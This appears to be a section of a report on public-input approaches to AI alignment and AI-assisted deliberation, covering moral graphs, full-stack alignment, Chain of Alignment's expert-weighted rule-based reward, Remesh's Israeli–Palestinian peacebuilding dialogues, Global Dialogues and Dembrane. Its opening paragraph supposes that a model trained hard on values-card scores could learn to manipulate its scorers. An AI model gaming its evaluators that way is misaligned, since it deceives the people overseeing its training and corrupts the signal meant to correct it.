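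A similar objection applies to the moral graph itself. Klingefjord and colleagues argued that tying each value to a situation makes a model less likely to pursue it to extremes. But a model trained hard enough to score well on a values card could still learn to manipulate whoever does the scoring, no matter how carefully the card describes the value.

In July 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute widened its scope from AI models to the organisations around them. Its *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a research programme with more than 30 researchers. The accompanying position paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), argues that a model can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm if the operator's goals are bad for other people. For example, a person's wish for connection becomes engagement on a social media platform, daily active users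 for the company and quarterly revenue for investors.

Edelman and colleagues blamed this partly on how institutions represent what people want. Institutions often use preferences, which record which options people choose over others, but not why. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others, and someone who can't stop scrolling seems to want to scroll. Preferences also make arguments look like differences of taste. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings leave out the reasons that might persuade either group to change its mind.

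Written principles can include reasons but don't have to. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam. "Be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas. Slogans such as "Family Values" are also a problem because they may express a personal value or just loyalty to a political side.

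Their alternative is thick models of value, which include some account of what a value is, why it matters and how it relates to others. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without deciding what they say. A thick model might admit only criteria that people consider part of living well, as values cards do, or require a new value to correct a mistake in an old one. Values and norms could also qualify through their role in a community's practices, or because they hold up across many people's perspectives.

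But deciding what counts as a value is a substantial choice. The participant who thought other religions were false could reasonably complain that the format had removed the part they cared about most. The evidence is also thin. The paper's comparison table describes thick models as "Still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and its main worked example is the 2024 trial.

Edelman and colleagues also criticise generative social choice. They say AI representatives that extrapolate from people's past preferences lack accountability and ignore how people change their minds. They suggest moral graphs could guide such representatives instead. That would give the public reasons it could inspect, but the representatives would still extrapolate, so the accountability problem would remain.

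The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026) applied these ideas to the leading developers. It preferred Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, which describes a character in detail, to OpenAI's more rule-based Model Spec of the time. It noted that the constitution's account of honesty resembles a values card, without claiming any influence on it. It conceded that integrity doesn't guarantee good values, and that a rule is easier to contest and revise than a character.

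Its main criticism was that the constitution "still lacks a type system", a programming term for rules about what kinds of thing a program can handle. In reply to a reader, Klingefjord agreed that the term was imperfect and gave values cards as an example. He wrote that a preference for brownies over cookies reveals nothing substantial about how you want to live.

### Chain of Alignment: objectives from the public, rules from experts

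*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) divides the work differently. Its first author, Andrew Konya, is from Remesh, the company whose platform the Collective Dialogues team used, and three of his co-authors were on the Case Law team. Konya and his colleagues argued that when people rate a model's responses, their ratings mix what they want with what they expect to happen. For example, Alice may want a user in a health crisis to survive but, without medical training, pick a harmful response because she thinks it will help most. She may also seem to disagree with someone who wants the same outcome.

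The team's solution was to ask the public only about the outcomes it wanted and the values the model should respect along the way. Experts then predicted which behaviour would achieve them. The paper expresses this as a sum over all the objectives:

public alignment with a response ≈ sum of (how much the public wants an objective × how much the response changes the chance of achieving it)

The public supplies the first factor and the experts supply the second.

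Konya and colleagues tried this on three kinds of mental health query: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. They worked with about 600 members of the US public and seven mental health experts. Around 300 people discussed the subject in a collective dialogue on Remesh and submitted more than 1,000 statements. Only about ten people voted on each statement, so a model predicted the missing votes. GPT-4 turned the statements with high max-min agreement into draft objectives, which the experts revised.

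A second group of around 300 people voted on the revised objectives, this time without predicted votes. The team kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every subgroup it checked, including those based on party, religion and attitude to AI. Each kind of query ended up with five to seven each of good outcomes, bad outcomes to avoid, and values.

The experts and GPT-4 then produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of query. One rule is that the model should always acknowledge a user's distress immediately. Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective. The score for each rule and objective was the share of experts who said "help" minus the share who said "hurt", so it could range from −1 to 1. A rule's weight is its average score across all the objectives, and the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

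These weights go into a rule-based reward, a score for how well a response follows the rules. The team adapted the technique from earlier work, including some by OpenAI researchers. Another model, GPT-4o, checks the response against each rule and gives it a mark from 1 (follows) to −1 (breaks). The reward is then:

(sum of each rule's weight × its mark) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Suppose two rules have weights of 0.5 and 0.25. A response that follows the first and breaks the second scores (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.33. One that does the opposite scores about −0.33.

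To test the reward, mental health experts rated how well 65 responses served the objectives. Their ratings correlated strongly with the reward (0.841). The weights made little difference, since the correlation was still 0.833 when every rule counted equally. But 65 responses is a small sample, and the paper doesn't describe the raters as a separate panel from the experts who worked on the rules. If the same people did both, some of the agreement could reflect their shared assumptions about good care.

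A smaller result supports the idea of separating what people like from what works. Before judging a rule's effects, the experts said whether they personally supported it. A rule's usefulness for scoring responses had a weak negative correlation with their support for it and a weak positive correlation with their judgements of its effects.

### Shared will or general wording?

Between 96% and 98% of participants supported each set of objectives, and support was at least 92% in every group. An earlier version of the process, which asked the public about a policy for mental health queries, had reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect the increase came from separating aims from predictions.

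That is probably part of it, but there was no control group, and general wording could explain much of the difference. The objectives include "The user avoids impulsive actions" and a better understanding of the issue or diagnosis. Few people seem likely to vote against these. Another good outcome, for high-risk queries, is that the user takes "appropriate positive action". People could all support this while disagreeing about whether the model should urge someone to call the emergency services against their wishes.

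The sample's makeup probably matters less. Only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national survey, but the 92% minimum applies to the concerned group too. The agreement seems real, but it shows only that people want broadly the same things from a chatbot in a crisis, not what they would give up when two of those things conflict.

The reward cannot represent such priorities either. Participants ranked the objectives, but because nearly everyone supported them, the team set the public's support for each to 1. This removes the first factor from the sum, so only the experts' judgements determine the weights, and an objective that people ranked first counts as much as one they ranked last.

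This gives the experts more power than the division between aims and predictions suggests. They revised the objectives, helped write the rules, set the weights and supplied the ratings used to test the reward. The public approved the objectives but never voted on the rules. Some rules, such as never promising that a recommendation will improve symptoms, are mostly matters of clinical knowledge. Others involve a value judgement. Whether a model should "avoid offering unsolicited advice on personal decisions" depends partly on how much it should respect a user's independence when it thinks the user is making a mistake.

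Klingefjord and colleagues had already criticised methods that choose their experts in advance, citing earlier work by members of both teams behind Chain of Alignment. They said such methods keep new kinds of expertise from being recognised. For mental health, this objection is only partly convincing. Someone who has been through a crisis may know better than a clinician what it is like to receive a scripted reply, but that doesn't tell them which advice is safe for most people. The moral graph seems better suited to finding knowledge that comes from personal experience, and Chain of Alignment to using knowledge about which advice is safe.

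Chain of Alignment is also much closer to the process for mental health queries that OpenAI's Teddy Lee outlined in his 2024 talk. Konya and colleagues carried out both the public and expert halves. They proposed using the reward to train models, block bad responses or check a model before release, but didn't report that they or OpenAI had done any of these.

Before a developer did so, it could show members of the public pairs of responses in which two objectives conflict, and ask which objective should take priority. Support would almost certainly fall below 96%, but the answers would provide the priorities that the reward currently leaves out.

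## Dialogue platforms in public use: Remesh and Dembrane

In 2024, Andrew Konya of Remesh extended the approach behind Chain of Alignment from chatbots to peacebuilding. Between April and July, during the war in Gaza, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used it to look for demands they could make together. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) traces the method to the OpenAI grant. Ariel Procaccia is a co-author, but the dialogues used bridging-based ranking rather than his team's method for choosing slates.

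Konya co-founded Remesh in 2014, according to *Webinar on Collecting Public Opinion During Conflict*, a notice from WAPOR, an association of opinion researchers. The United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding since 2020, three years before the grants. It has run more than 60 dialogues, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti, and in Libya during ceasefire negotiations. Under the grant, the team developed a way to turn people's answers into a few agreed statements by combining the dialogues with bridging-based ranking and LLM drafting.

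### Three separate dialogues, then a joint one

Remesh worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 160 civil society organisations. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel each held a separate dialogue before a joint one. The first group would have no encouraging results from the others to build on, and the organisers chose Israeli Jews to go first because of the imbalance of power.

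Participants in the separate dialogues answered questions about their values, hopes for the future and "red lines", meaning things they would not do themselves or would not accept from the other side. For each side's top three red lines, Konya and colleagues found a related commitment from the other side. For example, Palestinians said they would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. Some matches are loose. Palestinians objected to people supporting the war and seeing the Israeli army as moral, while the related Israeli commitment was not to harm Palestinian civilians, which someone could keep and still support the war.

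Between rounds, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians discussed the results and planned the next questions. One Israeli red line was justifying the October 7th attack. Members worried that this would stop people from explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that people could discuss its causes but not call it morally right. This may be the project's best example of people working through a disagreement, and they did it in conversation rather than through the ranking or the LLM.

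### From open answers to a final vote

Each dialogue followed the same steps:

1. Participants took part anonymously in a collective dialogue. As in Chain of Alignment, software predicted the votes they did not cast.
2. The team selected statements that seemed to have support across groups.
3. GPT-4 picked out the separate ideas in those statements and wrote a clear version of each, keeping people's own words where it could.
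4. Native speakers checked the drafts, and representatives of all sides reviewed them.
5. Every participant voted on every final statement and ranked the statements in order. The team counted these votes without any AI predictions.

Representatives of each side also reviewed the questions beforehand and the results afterwards.

The final vote is important because the earlier steps can go wrong. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives the reported accuracy of Remesh's predicted votes as 75% to 80%, so a statement could reach the shortlist partly on predicted support that nobody had expressed.

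Wrong predictions can also keep a good statement out. When the team applied max-min agreement to many groups at once, such as those defined by age, gender and religiosity, one bad prediction about one group was enough to reject a statement. The team added the algorithm behind Community Notes, which estimates how far a statement leans to one side and how much appeal it has apart from that lean. Statements that did well on either measure went forward.

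The joint dialogue ran in Hebrew, Arabic and English, and Google Translate converted answers as people wrote them. The team also tested whether to instruct GPT-4 in English or in the participants' languages. Native speakers compared the resulting statements without knowing how the team had produced them. In every test, they preferred the version GPT-4 produced from instructions and examples in their own language.

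### Giving unequal groups equal weight

The organisers expected the groups to differ in size but did not want to turn people away to balance the numbers. They used three scores that do not depend on group size, including max-min agreement.

The other two use the rankings. A Dowdall score gives a statement 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. The team averaged the points within each group, then averaged the three results. Suppose the groups have 60, 40 and 20 members, and a statement comes first for all 20 people in the smallest group and third for everyone else. Weighting the groups equally gives it a score of (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.56, compared with 0.44 if every person counted equally.

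The team also held an instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each supporter's next choice. Each group's first-place votes again had the same total weight.

The choice of groups still affects the result. Two of the three groups were Palestinian, so Palestinians had two-thirds of the weight in the ranking scores. They would have had half if the organisers had recognised only two sides. Max-min agreement is less sensitive to this choice, since a statement scores low if any one group gives it low support.

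### What the peacebuilders agreed on

About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues and about 120 in the joint one. The joint dialogue produced five demands for world leaders and five messages to residents of the region. The table shows the level of agreement with each statement in the group that supported it least.

| Statement | Lowest agreement | Dowdall score | Runoff place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
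| **To world leaders** | | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 | 2 |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% | 0.29 | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 | 5 |
| **To residents** | | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 | 1 |
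| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 0.49 | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 0.43 | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 | 5 |

Nearly everyone agreed with all five demands, but the rankings show that the ceasefire and hostage release mattered far more to people than the rest. Chain of Alignment left this kind of priority out of its reward. The order of the other demands is less clear. Recognising both sides' trauma came second in the runoff but had the lowest Dowdall score, probably because some people ranked it very high and many others ranked it low.

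Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging methods tend to favour bland statements. The demand to end the occupation is fairly specific, though, and 84% support in every group is notable even among peacebuilders. The ceasefire demand combines two things people wanted but leaves negotiators to settle who should act first and on what terms.

The participants were also already committed to peacebuilding, so the results can't show what most Israelis or Palestinians think. The team put only promising statements to the final vote and published only those meant for outside use. It withheld the scores for each side because people might use them to stir up division. That is a sensible precaution in a war, but it makes the agreement look more complete than it was.

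ALLMEP reported in an October 2024 summary that agreement across the groups was generally above 60%. Jewish Israelis put more emphasis on relationships and trauma, and Palestinians on justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. On strategy, 53% of participants prioritized pressure on political leaders and 42% prioritized building public support.

There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much the technology contributed. Two months of separate meetings and a joint conference might have produced similar demands without it. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research. They argue reasonably that the technology saved time, since LLM drafting took a few hours and agreeing on sensitive wording can take months.

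### AI Pulse after 2024

ALLMEP calls the wider project AI Pulse. Sources give different figures for how many people took part in 2024. Konya and colleagues say more than 100, ALLMEP says over 140 and WAPOR says about 138. These figures are compatible if ALLMEP and WAPOR counted everyone who joined at least one dialogue. That total would be 140 if about 80 people from the separate dialogues returned for the joint one.

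The Paris Peace Forum's project profile *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) reports 420 peacebuilders. That is too high for the 2024 dialogues, which would total only about 220 even counting returning participants twice. The figure may include later participants or separate counts for follow-up polls.

The project has since grown. In June 2025, about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders joined a dialogue and poll before an international meeting on the two-state solution, according to ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*. ALLMEP also surveyed representative samples of the public. It asked Israelis about security in April and about regional normalisation in May, and a September study covered Israelis, Palestinians and Americans. ALLMEP reports that a regional agreement including a Palestinian state had far more support than annexation or prolonged conflict.

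The public work deals with one of the main weaknesses of the 2024 dialogues. Konya and colleagues had noted the lack of a representative online panel for places like the West Bank, and ALLMEP and Remesh then planned to build one. But ALLMEP still describes cross-border dialogue between the two publics as a goal. Its list of studies ends in September 2025, although it calls AI Pulse ongoing. ALLMEP says the findings have informed advocacy in the United States and Europe, but it doesn't identify a government decision that they changed.

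### Global Dialogues

Remesh also supplies the platform for Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) built the series with Remesh and Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. CIP's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. CIP repeats some questions in every round to track changes over time, and partner organisations can submit others. The data is openly available.

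CIP was not one of the ten grant teams, so this is a separate use of the same platform. It had worked before with OpenAI, one of several "committed audiences" that promised to take public views into account in 2023 and 2024.

The dialogues run every two months. The six held in 2025 had more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, according to *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) review of the year. CIP says organizations including Meta, the AI developer Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate.

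CIP also uses a platform called Weval to turn public views into tests for AI models. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias. CIP says Weval results influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025, but it gives no example of a specific change to a model. All of this is CIP's own account, and outsiders would have difficulty checking this influence.

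The dialogues are also used to test "digital twins", AI simulations of how people would answer. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that they serve as ground truth for checking how well a model predicts a particular group's answers. Kraiczy and colleagues proposed a chatbot that would consult simulated people, and it would need a check like this.

### Is there a collective will to measure?

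According to WAPOR's notice, Konya founded Remesh to "establish the Truth of a population". Revel and Pénigaud object to the idea behind phrases like this, that a population already has a single will which the right instrument could measure.

Part of their argument comes from voting theory. Suppose four voters rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If only first places count, A wins. But if a first place earns two points and a second earns one, B wins by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, and the votes alone don't determine which result is the group's real choice. The peacebuilders' demand about trauma is a practical example, because it ranked second on one score and last on another.

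People's answers also depend on how and when someone asks. Agnew reports that 37% of people in the Global Dialogues thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. In CIP's review of the year, 58% thought this of local elected representatives. The wording differs, and the figures may come from different rounds, so it is hard to choose one as the measure of public trust in AI.

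Revel and Pénigaud make the more technical objection that bridging scores can rank an opinion almost nobody holds above one with far more support. In a group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who otherwise agree only within their own party, one member of each party might share an unusual opinion. That opinion has 1% support in both parties, so it scores higher than a statement with 100% support in one party and none in the other.

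They don't argue for abandoning these tools, because they think the results can help a public understand itself and find agreement it had overlooked. The danger comes when a government treats the results as binding, or dismisses opponents on the grounds that a machine has already established what the people want.

This criticism applies only weakly to the peacebuilder dialogues, because a minimum level of support and the final vote prevent the 1% problem, and the participants were making demands in their own name. It applies more to CIP's plans. By 2027, CIP wants Global Dialogues and Weval to inform decisions about which AI models developers release and governments buy. Public input could improve those decisions, but officials would still have to defend the choice of questions, groups and scoring rules.

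Revel and Pénigaud suggest an "AI Reflector", an LLM that would first help people think through their views and then summarise everyone's. This might produce more considered answers than quick votes on Remesh. But, as they recognise, a summary without votes would be harder to check. The process would probably need something like the peacebuilders' final vote.

### From Common Ground to Dembrane

Participants on Remesh mostly read and rate one another's text. The Deliberation at Scale team wanted people to talk, so it built Common Ground, a tool for small-group video calls with an AI facilitator. In its third test, 449 people gave 6,835 opinions on 602 statements and agreed on 226, according to a team member's account in Innovation Origins, a Dutch news site. That averages about 11 opinions per statement, so many of the agreements probably reflect only a few people's opinions. Some participants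 also left mid-discussion.

Evelien Nieuwenburg and Jorim Theuns founded Dembrane, the Eindhoven start-up that led the team, in 2023. Innovation Origins described the project as finished, and Dembrane moved on to a newer tool that records in-person conversations, transcribes them and uses AI to identify the main themes. This tool seems to have replaced Common Ground, which was built for video calls, in Dembrane's work, though it is unclear whether anyone still runs Common Ground.

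The change reduces AI's role in the conversation but gives it more influence over the results. People run the discussion themselves, and a model, rather than a vote, determines the themes. In *Dembrane*, a 2025 conference profile from Impact Days, the company says its reports are ready quickly enough for participants to comment on them within a coffee break. That gives people a chance to correct mistakes, but a few comments are weaker evidence of agreement than a vote by everyone.

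The Dutch bank Rabobank gave Dembrane an innovation loan in 2024 and became a client, according to IO+'s *Dembrane wants to find the voice of the citizen with AI* (2024). Go Vocal, which helps governments consult residents, has connected Dembrane's tool to its own platform so that officials can include meetings and street interviews. In Ukraine, organisers of a Deliberative Democracy Lab experimented with the tool in May 2026. Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) reports their impressions that it spared people from taking notes and that the results improved when groups returned to it more often. The organisers did not make a measured comparison.

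### What AI4Deliberation has delivered

Dembrane is also part of AI4Deliberation, a €3 million European research project with 13 organisations that began in early 2025. The European Commission funds it, according to IO+'s *Empowering every voice* (2024). The project aims to give governments AI tools and guidance for large-scale deliberation, with four pilots on subjects that include climate change and long Covid, according to the EU's description on CORDIS, *Ethical AI tools for gamified mass deliberation assessment*.

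So far the project has mostly produced preparatory work. Jungherr et al. reviewed earlier research and surveyed likely users about their needs. Veri, Flechtner and Veri wrote a guide to designing large deliberations, with an interactive tool that lets organisers explore their options. Koutavelis et al. describe the technical work, including a test environment for open-source AI models and plans for services such as translation, moderation and summaries in the German, Greek, Italian and international pilots.

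The EU's publication list, on the CORDIS page *Artificial Intelligence for Institutionalised, Multimodal, Gamified, Mass Democratic Deliberations*, has 11 papers and no pilot results. Several papers concern argument mining, the use of software to find claims and reasons in text. The pilots matter most because AI4Deliberation (2025) acknowledged in a presentation that it was unsure whether citizens would use and trust these tools, or how the tools would fit into existing procedures.

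### Does AI help people deliberate?

Theuns has since co-written a paper on how tools like Dembrane's could do harm. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the research institute DemocracyNext, argues that deliberation is valuable partly because it gives people practice at seven skills, which it calls "muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. The same AI tool may strengthen these skills or do the work in people's place, depending on how organisers use it.

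Chwalisz and colleagues' example for collaboration applies directly to Dembrane. If organisers present an LLM's summary of the transcripts to the group as "what you said", participants skip the work of reaching a shared judgement. If a facilitator checks a first draft and the group then revises it, the summary can help them do that work. Chwalisz and colleagues also warn against AI moderators that decide who speaks and enforce rigid time limits. They prefer transcription that frees a human facilitator to focus on the group. This is closer to what Dembrane now sells than to Common Ground.

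Theuns has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but acting on it also takes effort from his company's customers. A city that buys the tool to save time may be tempted to skip the revision stage, because much of the remaining work is there. Chwalisz and colleagues present the link between stronger abilities and better decisions as a hypothesis and leave measuring the effects of different designs to future work. Researchers could start by having some groups revise an AI summary and others write their own, then comparing how well members of each could explain what they had decided and why.
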